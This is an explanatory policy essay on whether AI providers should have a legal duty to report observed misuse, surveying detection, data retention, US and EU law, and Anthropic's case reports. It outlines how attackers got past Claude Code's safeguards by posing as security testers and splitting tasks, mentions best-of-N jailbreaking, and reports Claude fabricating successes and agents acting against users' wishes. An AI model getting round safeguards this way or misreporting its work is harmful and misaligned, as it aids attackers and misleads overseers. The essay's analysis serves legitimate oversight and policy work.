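# Should AI providers have a duty to notify deployers, victims or authorities about misuse they observe?

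## What AI providers can see and whom they could tell

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and gives others access to it, either directly, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or through businesses that build the model into their products. Users' messages and the model's replies pass through the provider's computers. Most of this traffic is ordinary, but some comes from people who are seeking help with a cyberattack, using a stolen account, or describing a killing they say will happen. Providers search for such misuse, mainly to enforce their own rules, and when they find it they can block the request or close the account. The law could also require them to notify the business whose product the wrongdoer used, the person or organisation under attack, or the police.

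### Provider, deployer and end user

The end user of a consumer chatbot, meaning the person typing, has an account directly with the provider. The provider usually holds the user's email address and conversation history, and perhaps payment details.

Access through an API (application programming interface, a connection by which one company's software sends requests to another's) puts a business between the AI provider and the user. A bank that wants a chatbot for its customers, for example, builds the chat window, sends each question to the provider's model and displays the answer. The bank is the deployer and has a contract with the provider. Its customers have their contracts with the bank, so the provider may not know who is asking.

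In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe that model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while downstream businesses better understand the setting in which people use the system. The Act divides those businesses into companies that provide an AI system and "deployers" that use one under their own authority. A bank that builds and runs its own chatbot could be both. This section uses "deployer" for either role, because in both cases the model provider sees a customer account sending requests.

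A deployer can help the provider link requests from the same end user by attaching a safety identifier to each one, a code that stays the same for that user without naming them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the username or email address, which means using a one-way function to turn it into a meaningless string, and sending a session code for visitors who have not logged in. The provider can then tell, for example, that forty suspicious requests came from one person, but it needs the deployer to identify that person. Identifiers are optional. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaves the choice to deployers in its *API Safeguards Tools* and suggests that they store an ID with every call so that they can find the offending text later.

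Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a deployer's whole organisation can temporarily lose access over suspicious activity if the deployer does not send identifiers for its end users. If it does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Some deployers reach model providers through an intermediary. Vercel, for instance, runs a gateway that passes on an end user's identifier only if the deployer sets it.

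### How misuse comes to light

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, gives the clearest account of how a provider detects and handles misuse. Automated systems called classifiers first score each prompt and answer for type of harm and severity. Other software then tracks how often a customer's harmful content turns up over time, how severe it is, and whether the pattern looks deliberate, as with repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). Flagged material may then go to review, by default by another AI model. An authorised employee reads the text only when the automated reviewer is unavailable or not confident enough. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

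Providers can detect some misuse only by looking at requests together. One example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Espionage and data-extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for signs of account-level trouble. The company's investigators also compare spikes in activity with normal use, follow hacker forums, and check outside threat reports against their own records. A provider may therefore learn of an attack partly from sources outside its own traffic.

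Human reviewers have more context when they assess misuse of consumer products. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read a flagged ChatGPT exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case to a deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for signs of serious real-world harm.

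Providers can act against accounts with varying severity. For API traffic, OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs more checks, block one safety identifier completely, or cut off an organisation whose high-risk requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure is not a count of crimes, because the grounds for action include breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and of its policy on supported regions.

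This process produces a finding that someone broke the provider's rules. It doesn't require anyone to establish whether a crime took place, who committed it, or whether anyone was harmed, but a duty to notify would depend on at least some of those facts.

### What limits the view

The simplest limit on what providers can see is how long they keep records. By default, OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Google keeps the same material from its Gemini API for 55 days, and Google Cloud keeps prompts logged for abuse monitoring for up to 90 days. A provider that learns of an attack months later may have no records left to search, unless it had already flagged the traffic or the law required it to keep them.

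Under zero data retention, the provider stores no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI offers this to approved API customers, who are responsible for policing their own users and meeting any legal reporting requirements that apply to them. Automated checks still run, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing ones judge each interaction separately. OpenAI can therefore know that a request triggered a classifier without having a copy of the request. Its newer scheme, Private Safety Processing, lets software look for patterns across interactions while the customer keeps either the content or the keys that decrypt it. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose whether to share more, so the deployer knows more about what OpenAI's system found than OpenAI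 does.

In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even from customers who had zero retention on earlier ones. It has since loosened this requirement for eligible businesses, which, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, can temporarily use Claude Fable 5.2 and its two predecessors with zero retention for internal applications, until a system is available that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. How much a provider can see therefore depends on contract terms that can change within months, and a duty to notify might itself change those terms.

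Some customers keep automated monitoring and opt out of human review. Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

A cloud company that resells an AI model may be able to see how customers use it even if the developer cannot. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft runs the model and monitors its use, and OpenAI has no access to the prompts or answers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, likewise gives model developers no access to logs or customer content on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days by default, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. However, an answer on Microsoft's support forum, citing the company's documentation, says that Anthropic itself runs the Claude models that Microsoft sells. A law that placed the duty to notify on the model's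 developer would, on Bedrock, bind a company that never sees the traffic.

### What a duty would consist of

A duty is an obligation that someone outside the company can enforce. A permission makes disclosure lawful but leaves the choice to the provider, and a policy is a rule the provider sets and can change. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats of serious physical harm to others to law enforcement, and that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. By April 2026 its wording for an imminent and credible risk to others was firmer, "we notify law enforcement", but this was still a policy. OpenAI does have a duty under US law to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and it keeps flagged images for manual review even where a customer has zero retention.

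Anyone drafting a wider duty would have to settle seven things.

- The trigger is the event that sets the duty off. It could be any serious breach of the provider's rules, or only a threat to life.
- The degree of certainty could be a classifier's flag, a reviewer's reasonable suspicion, or actual knowledge, the legal term for knowing a fact as opposed to having been able to find it out.
- The recipient could be the deployer, the victim, an authority, or several of them in a fixed order.
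- The deadline pulls against certainty, because every further round of review takes time.
- The content of the notice could be a bare warning, account details, or the conversation itself.
- Legal protection for the sender decides whether a person whom the provider wrongly reported can sue it.
- The penalty is what the provider faces for staying silent.

Heavy penalties for silence, combined with full protection for mistaken reports, would give a provider a strong incentive to report everything it flags. It is hard to set how certain a provider must be before it has to report, because a flag can mean very little. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* covers automated alerts to deployers when an AI agent, a model acting on a user's behalf, may have moved sensitive data or made destructive changes against the user's wishes. OpenAI cautions that such a flag is a reason to look at what the agent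 did and does not establish that anyone broke a rule. The check also runs after the fact, so the action may be complete before the alert goes out.

### Four cases

In Case A, an end user of a bank's chatbot asks for help writing malware. The provider could tell the bank, the intended target if the user named one, or the police. The provider does not know who the user is, and has at most a hashed code that the bank could match to a customer. It cannot tell whether the model's answer became a working program. The user may even be testing the chatbot for the bank, since OpenAI advises deployers to attack their own products to find weaknesses. OpenAI also accepts that its cybersecurity checks will sometimes flag legitimate research.

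In Case B, a thief steals a deployer's access key, the secret string that identifies its account, and uses it to send requests. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes intruders who take over a customer's cloud credentials and resell access to the models while the customer gets the bill. The deployer is a victim as well as a customer, and it can revoke the key as soon as it learns of the theft. The provider could also notify the police and anyone the thief attacks with the model's help. But a burst of strange traffic could equally come from a new product launch or a dishonest employee. The provider also can't be sure that anyone reads messages sent to the account's contact address, or that the thief doesn't control it.

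In Case C, an employee pastes customer records into a prompt. Nobody means any harm, and a classifier trained to find weapons or malware may treat the text as routine office work. The employer is the obvious party to notify. The provider could also notify the customers in the records or a data protection regulator. But it does not know whether the records are real or test data, whether the employer approved this use, or what the employer promised its customers. It may not know who the employer is, since a personal account need not name a workplace. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* notes that customer data ends up in personal AI accounts when staff lack a convenient approved tool.

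In Case D, a person describes a plan to shoot others. The provider could tell the police, the intended victims, or someone close to the person, such as a parent. If the conversation took place in a consumer chatbot, the provider has the person's account and perhaps months of messages, but it does not know whether the plan is real, whether the person owns a gun, or, in many cases, where the person is and which police force to call. OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible because a user who poses a real danger may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. If the person writes the same words in a deployer's app, the provider may have only a user code and the deployer's address, and asking the deployer for a name takes time.

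Some would leave such cases to the provider's judgment. They argue that the company with the evidence can best decide whom to warn, and that the law should permit disclosure without requiring it. Supporters of a duty to deployers and victims want the law to require providers to warn the people who can stop the harm or protect themselves, such as the bank in case A and the owner of the key in case B. Supporters of a duty to report to the authorities cite case D and argue that a company that learns of a serious threat to life should not be free to keep it to itself. Opponents of any duty reply that it would make providers watch private conversations on the state's behalf, which would reduce the privacy and free expression of people who have done nothing wrong.

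## What the law already requires providers to report

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law requiring AI providers to report misuse. Providers instead have narrower duties, some written for online services of every kind and others for serious incidents involving AI models. The last column of the table shows whether each rule covers what a user does with a model or only a failure of the model or system.

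| Rule and status | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Covers misuse by a user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A (US federal law), in force | Actual knowledge of an apparent child sexual exploitation offence | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | As soon as reasonably possible | $850,000 for the largest services and $600,000 for others; $1 million and $850,000 for repeat failures | Yes |
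| SB 53 (California), in force | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Only in a catastrophe |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Determination that a critical safety incident has occurred | State Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only in a catastrophe |
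| Chatbot laws in 12 US states, three in force and nine from 2027 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm | The user, who receives crisis resources | None for a report | Varies by state | Not as a duty to report |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 (EU), in force | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Promptly | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Yes, if the service counts as hosting |
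| GDPR, Article 33(2) (EU), in force | A processor becomes aware of a personal data breach | The controller, often the deployer | Without undue delay | €10 million or 2% of turnover | Only if it exposes personal data |
| AI Act, Article 20 (EU), from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules | Distributors and deployers, plus authorities if the system poses a risk | Immediately | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No |
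| AI Act, Article 26 (EU), same dates | The deployer of a high-risk system finds a risk or a serious incident | The system's provider and the authorities | Immediately for a serious incident | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Possibly, but the deployer reports |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU), in force | A serious incident involving a model with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Possibly, after serious harm |
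| AI Act, Article 73 (EU), little effect until the high-risk rules apply | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Administrative fines | Possibly, after serious harm |

### The federal duty on child sexual abuse

Section 2258A of the US criminal code is the only rule in the table that clearly requires an AI company to report a user to an outside body. It applies to any "provider", which means an electronic communication service or a remote computing service, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). Federal law defines a remote computing service as one that offers the public computer storage or processing over a network, which describes a chatbot fairly well.

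Under the statute as it stood in April 2026, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, a provider must report once it has actual knowledge of facts from which an offence against a child is apparent. But Congress left reporting to the provider's discretion if the facts indicate only that an offence involving child sexual abuse material may be planned or imminent.

The statute does not define actual knowledge. An employee who has opened an abusive image clearly has it, but it is less clear whether a company has it when its classifier has flagged an image that nobody has viewed. The statute states that providers need not monitor users or search for offences, and it punishes only a "knowing and willful" failure to report, so a company that never looks for offences does not violate it.

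The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) added child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors to the offences that providers must report. Both can appear in conversations without images, so the change matters for text-based AI services. The Act also raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest services, and required providers to preserve what they report for a year instead of 90 days.

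A report must include the provider's contact details and the facts, but the provider decides whether to include the user's identity, location or messages. The statute refers only to information within the provider's custody or control, so it does not oblige a model provider to ask a deployer which user a safety identifier refers to. A neighbouring section protects providers from most lawsuits over their reports, with exceptions for misconduct such as malice or recklessness. Reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private nonprofit, which makes them available to law enforcement.

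### State laws on AI incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports about the most powerful AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
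- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised.

Only the last of these can readily include misuse, and its threshold is very high. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A developer would have to report it if a user killed 60 people with a nerve agent that the model had helped to make, but not if the model refused to help and nobody was harmed. A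 ransomware attack might fall outside the definition, however much damage it caused, if a criminal directed every step.

SB 53 also has a 24-hour reporting rule for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule does not cover one person's plan to shoot others, because such a plan does not qualify as a critical safety incident.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but the civil penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The duty falls on the company that trained the model, even where only a cloud reseller can see the traffic. The law doesn't require anyone to tell the deployer or the victim.

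California may extend these rules. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a September 2026 executive order that asked state agencies for recommendations on matters including expanded incident reporting. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Providers' duties are still those in SB 53, because recommendations do not amend a statute.

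Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments she signed in March 2026 align it with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it should leave much the same gap on misuse. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe as 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. That wording gives a company some control over when the 72 hours begin. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that the state's attorney general can enforce the Act but private citizens cannot sue under it.

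### State chatbot laws

Twelve states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots, which hold continuing, human-like conversations with users. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis or mental health services. New York's, California's and Hawaii's laws are already in force.

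Several of the laws extend the protocol to other dangers, including violence towards other people. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require procedures for escalating repeated or severe cases. But the review by Tobey and colleagues mentions no duty to alert police, family or a potential victim. These laws require the company to look for danger, which section 2258A expressly does not, but the company's duty is to help the user. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that serve business purposes or other narrow functions, so they usually wouldn't cover a bank's customer service assistant.

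### European rules on threats and data breaches

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online intermediaries, comes closest to a duty to report case D. Article 18 applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. The service must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which state that is, it must inform the police where it has its EU base or legal representative, Europol, or both. Article 18 requires less certainty than the US federal rule and makes reports of likely future crimes compulsory.

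The reporting duty does not require companies to search for crimes. Article 8 of the same Act rules out any general obligation to monitor, and the preamble adds that the Act gives no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes.

Article 18 binds an AI provider only if its chatbot is a hosting service, which the Act defines as one that stores information provided by a user at that user's request. The Act, which dates from 2022, does not mention chatbots. A consumer chatbot that saves conversations and uploaded files for later use seems to fit the definition, at least for what the user provides. The model's replies fit less well because the provider's own system produces them, but in case D the alarming words came from the user.

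The argument is weaker for a model that a deployer uses through an API. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days to detect abuse stores them for its own purposes, not at the customer's request. Under zero data retention, it doesn't store them at all. If the deployer's app saves the conversation, the deployer is the more likely host. The duty would then fall on a company that may have no one reviewing conversations.

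The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring providers to warn deployers. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A deployer is typically the controller of its customers' data, and the model provider is its processor. Under Article 33(2), a processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller, not the processor, has to judge how serious the breach is. The controller must notify the data protection regulator, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected.

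Under this chain, the business that knows whose data it holds gets the first warning and makes the harder decisions. But the duty applies only to personal data breaches, which are security failures that lead to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a phishing email breaks the provider's rules but may not expose any data. US states have comparable laws. California, for example, requires a business that holds personal information belonging to another business to notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach.

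### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers and deployers to inform each other, mostly about faults and accidents. Under Article 20, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers if it has reason to think the system doesn't meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor high-risk systems and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents. Neither article requires a provider to tell a deployer that an end user is trying to write malware. "Provider" here means the company that supplies the finished system, which may not be the one that runs the underlying model.

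These two articles do not apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also find that malicious misuse gets relatively little attention in the Act. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires much more, including extensive measures to prevent such misuse.

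Article 55 already applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the definition includes indirect harm, a killing that someone planned with a model's help could arguably count, but a plan that nobody has carried out could not.

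### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Providers have even fewer duties elsewhere, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The survey covers the EU and nineteen countries or territories without a frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Five researchers read the original legal texts, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026. They recorded a rule as absent only after completing a search for it, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

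The researchers checked each reporting duty for four elements: who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens if nobody sends it. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting for serious incidents. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution on generative AI in the courts. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no such duty of their own.

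Nine of the 27 provisions place the duty on a provider, and only three of those, all from the EU, are binding and in force. Elsewhere the duty usually falls on deployers, financial companies, online intermediaries or public bodies. India's 2026 rules, for instance, require intermediaries to report material involving an offence that another law already makes reportable. An intermediary that fails to act can lose its protection from liability for what users post. Schwab and colleagues attribute this pattern to regulators building on their existing powers over those organisations.

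The survey counts Article 73 of the AI Act, on serious incidents involving high-risk systems, among the three provisions in force. Article 73 may be formally in force, but it can have little effect until the postponed rules on those systems apply. More importantly for misuse, the survey counts only duties that begin once serious harm has occurred and leaves out most law that isn't specifically about AI, so a rule like Article 18 of the Digital Services Act would not appear in it. The survey is therefore good evidence that few countries make AI providers report accidents, but weaker evidence about whether any make them report threats.

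### How the rules apply to cases A to D

In case A, where an end user of a bank's chatbot asks for help with malware, the provider can block the user and has no legal duty to tell the bank, the intended target or anyone else. The request involves no child abuse or breach of personal data, and it has not yet caused harm. In Europe, a duty could arise if there were further facts. If the user wanted to disable hospital equipment, Article 18 might require a report to the police, provided the service counts as hosting. If the malware later caused serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, the provider might have to report to the AI Office under Article 55.

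In Case B, the stolen access key, the provider may have a legal duty to tell the deployer, depending on what the key gives access to. If the thief can read stored conversations or files that contain personal data, the GDPR requires a provider acting as the deployer's processor to notify the deployer once it becomes aware of the breach. US state breach laws may require the same for some kinds of personal information. These laws do not apply if the thief only sends new prompts and runs up the bill, although the deployer has just as much reason to want to know. They also do not require the provider to warn the people whom the thief attacks with the model's help.

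Case C probably creates no duty for the provider under data protection law. When an employee pastes customer records into an approved business account, the provider receives data that the employer, its customer, has chosen to send. When the employee uses a personal account, the employer may well have suffered an unauthorised disclosure, but the provider is not acting as the employer's processor, so Article 33(2) does not require it to tell the employer. The employer's own 72-hour reporting deadline starts running only when it becomes aware of the breach, and it may never find out.

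The law treats Case D, the planned shooting, differently in the EU and the US. In the EU, the provider of a consumer chatbot that stores its users' conversations plausibly has a duty under Article 18 to inform the police promptly once it suspects that the crime is likely. If the user writes the same words in a deployer's app, the duty may fall on the deployer instead, or on nobody if neither company stores the conversation.

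None of the US laws in the table requires the provider to call the police or warn the intended victims, though some state chatbot laws may require it to offer the user help. SB 53 would not apply even after a massacre if a person fired the gun and the model had only helped plan it. In the EU, Article 55 might require the provider to report to the AI Office after such a massacre.

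## The case for leaving notification to the provider's judgment

Because the law requires so little, AI providers mostly decide for themselves whom to tell about misuse. Robert Diab, who teaches law at Thompson Rivers University in Canada, thinks they should keep that freedom when handling violent threats. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, written after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Diab points out that professionals who assess threats consider a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, as well as the person's words. A chatbot company usually has only the words. If the law punished it for missing a real threat, it would report many ambiguous ones, and the police would have to sort through them.

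Some commentators would send these reports to an independent agency staffed by trained assessors. Diab replies that the agency would work from the same fragments, and that providers would still have to scan and interpret millions of private conversations to supply them. Diab would prefer that governments negotiate voluntary standards with each major provider, with help from police and mental health professionals. Canada's AI minister has begun such talks with OpenAI, which agreed to set up a direct line to the national police and review past cases.

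This argument applies less well to hacking, so the case for discretion there has to rest on other grounds. A provider whose model is breaking into a company's database may be able to see the crime as it happens, and doesn't need to guess what the user will do next.

### Rules that fall behind

In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI called AI investigations "an evolving discipline", and later events support that description. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign in which one group had handed most of the work to AI. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every type of attacker it investigated was working this way, including a lone political activist. The company had also found people using Claude to write software for missiles and armed drones, a kind of misuse it had not reported before. A legislator listing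 reportable misuse in 2025 could easily have left out weapons software.

It can be just as hard to predict who needs to know. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude was posing as about three-quarters of the people. Over two weeks, these fake people talked to at least 25,000 users. Anthropic gave details to Apple and Google, which run the app stores, and to other AI companies whose models the studio was using. A law that named only deployers, victims and police as recipients would not have required notice to the companies best placed to shut the scheme down. Legislators could instead require notice to anyone able to prevent the harm, but the provider would then have to work out who that was, which would leave it much of its discretion.

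### Watching before warning

Investigators may want to delay a warning until they know how far a campaign extends. A company that learns of an intruder will change its passwords, and the intruder may then abandon the accounts the provider was following. Closing accounts can have the same effect. One platform gave virologists covert access to Claude, in one case for work that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days.

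But delay can harm the victim far more than it helps the investigator. Anthropic describes one intrusion in which the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. None of its case studies describes a decision to leave an attacker active in order to learn more, so they offer little support for watching and waiting. A duty to notify could also make room for investigations, as many US data breach laws do by letting a company postpone its notice if the police say that it would hamper their work.

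### Permission with legal protection

A provider that suspects a customer of a crime, but isn't sure, has a good reason to keep quiet. The customer may sue for defamation or breach of privacy if the accusation is wrong, and the provider will usually face no consequences for saying nothing. A duty with heavy penalties for failing to report would instead push it to report too much.

Under permission with immunity, the law would allow the provider to share what it knows, protect it from lawsuits if it acted in good faith, and leave it to judge whether a warning would help. The provider would no longer have a legal reason to withhold useful details or to send a warning it thought worthless. If the theory is right, victims would get fewer but better warnings.

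US law already leaves some disclosures to the provider's judgment. The Stored Communications Act lets an online service give a user's messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. That exception does not cover disclosure to the intended victim. For hacking, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by protecting companies from lawsuits when they shared technical signs of an attack with each other or with the government. The Act explicitly created no duty to share.

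Immunity helps only if providers stay silent because they fear lawsuits. A provider that says nothing because the story would embarrass it, or because nobody has time to find the right contact, would behave just as before. But if the immunity also covered a decision to stay silent, victims could not sue a provider that knew about an attack and told nobody, which would remove one of the few pressures on it to speak.

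### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic chose to warn victims of a hacking operation that it detected in mid-September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operation targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Express Tribune reported that Beijing denied any involvement.

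The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into small technical jobs that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, at times performing several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a system to breaking into it. The deception worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

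Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated how far the operation went, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also informed industry partners. It published its account in November, about two months after it first noticed the activity. None of the laws in the previous section clearly required it to warn the targets.

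The case also gives a reason to allow providers some time. Claude often exaggerated its success to the attackers and occasionally made things up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. If it had passed on Claude's claims immediately, several organisations might have searched for an intruder who had never got in. Still, a short warning limited to the fact that they were targets would have been accurate on the first day, when it would also have been most useful.

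Anthropic does not say how many organisations it notified, when it notified them, or how it decided whether a notice was appropriate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the warnings came in time to help.

### What misuse reports reveal about notification

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish accounts of how people abuse AI or attack computer systems. OpenAI's October 2025 report, for instance, describes banning a group of Chinese-language accounts that were using ChatGPT for help with phishing. Much of the company's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and covert influence campaigns. In an earlier report with the same title (2025), OpenAI said it shares this work to help governments and industry partners prevent abuse. With that aim, it makes sense to write mostly about the attackers and to treat whether anyone warned the victims as a side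 issue.

The table lists eight cases from Anthropic's reports of November 2025 and September 2026, which usually describe how the company responded. These cases cannot show how other providers behave.

| Case | What Anthropic found | Action on accounts | Whom it reports telling | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign | About 30 organisations targeted and a handful breached | Banned as it identified them | Affected organisations "as appropriate", authorities, industry partners | Affected organisations during a ten-day investigation; others not stated |
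| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Data theft from companies and thousands of their customer organisations | Banned | Victims, authorities, industry partners | Not stated |
| Chinese-speaking hacking group | About 50 organisations targeted; students' and citizens' personal data taken | Banned | Nobody specified | – |
| Dating app network | At least 25,000 people talking to AI characters | Banned | Apple, Google, other AI companies | Not stated |
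| Covert access for virologists | A platform serving dozens of researchers, including one project on chikungunya | Banned, but the operator returned within days | Affected AI companies, government authorities | At the end of the investigation in May 2026 |
| Recruitment of informants on Uyghurs in Syria | Profiling of individuals, offers of payment, and plans to discredit Uyghur journalists | Banned | Nobody specified | – |
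| Phone surveillance in Mali | Software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards | Banned, but the system kept running | Nobody specified | – |
| Rocket programme in Yemen | Guidance software and a test firing that appears to have failed | Banned | Public- and private-sector partners | Not stated |

Anthropic may have notified someone in the cases marked "Nobody specified." The company states in general terms that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but it doesn't always identify the cases.

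Anthropic reports contacting governments and other companies much more often than victims. In the September report, it mentions contacting victims only in the ShinyHunters case. It doesn't describe any attempt to reach the users of the dating apps, some of whom had confided serious illness or distress to what they thought was a person. Apple and Google may have been better able to contact them. Anthropic also doesn't report warning the Uyghur journalists, who would presumably have wanted to know that someone was planning a campaign against them.

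The owners of stolen access keys are in a similar position. The political activist mentioned earlier ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed its traffic with the owners' own. Anthropic does not say whether or when it told the owners.

It isn't always obvious that the provider should give the warning. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, was secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. One customer's requests contained working login details for several major Chinese companies. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers, and it doesn't report telling them itself. The customers had no relationship with Anthropic and had never agreed to send it anything.

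The reports give few dates, and they can appear long after the event. The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic stopped as far back as December 2025, so a victim who relied on it might have waited nine months.

Voluntary disclosure has worked better between companies. A tip from OpenAI about someone who kept returning to its platform led Anthropic to an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya. Discretion also let Anthropic protect people who might be innocent. In its biology cases, it withheld the researchers' institutions and countries because it did not claim that they intended harm and thought identifying them could put them in danger. A carefully written duty could also protect such people by keeping reports confidential, but a simple requirement to disclose could not.

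### When the provider's own model causes the harm

In 2026 some providers had to decide whom to tell about harm their own models had done during testing. Most of the reasons for discretion are weak in such cases. A provider can stop its own model without alerting an attacker, and there is no user whose privacy it might invade or whose intentions it might misread. However, the provider has more to lose by admitting what happened than it would if a user had misused the model.

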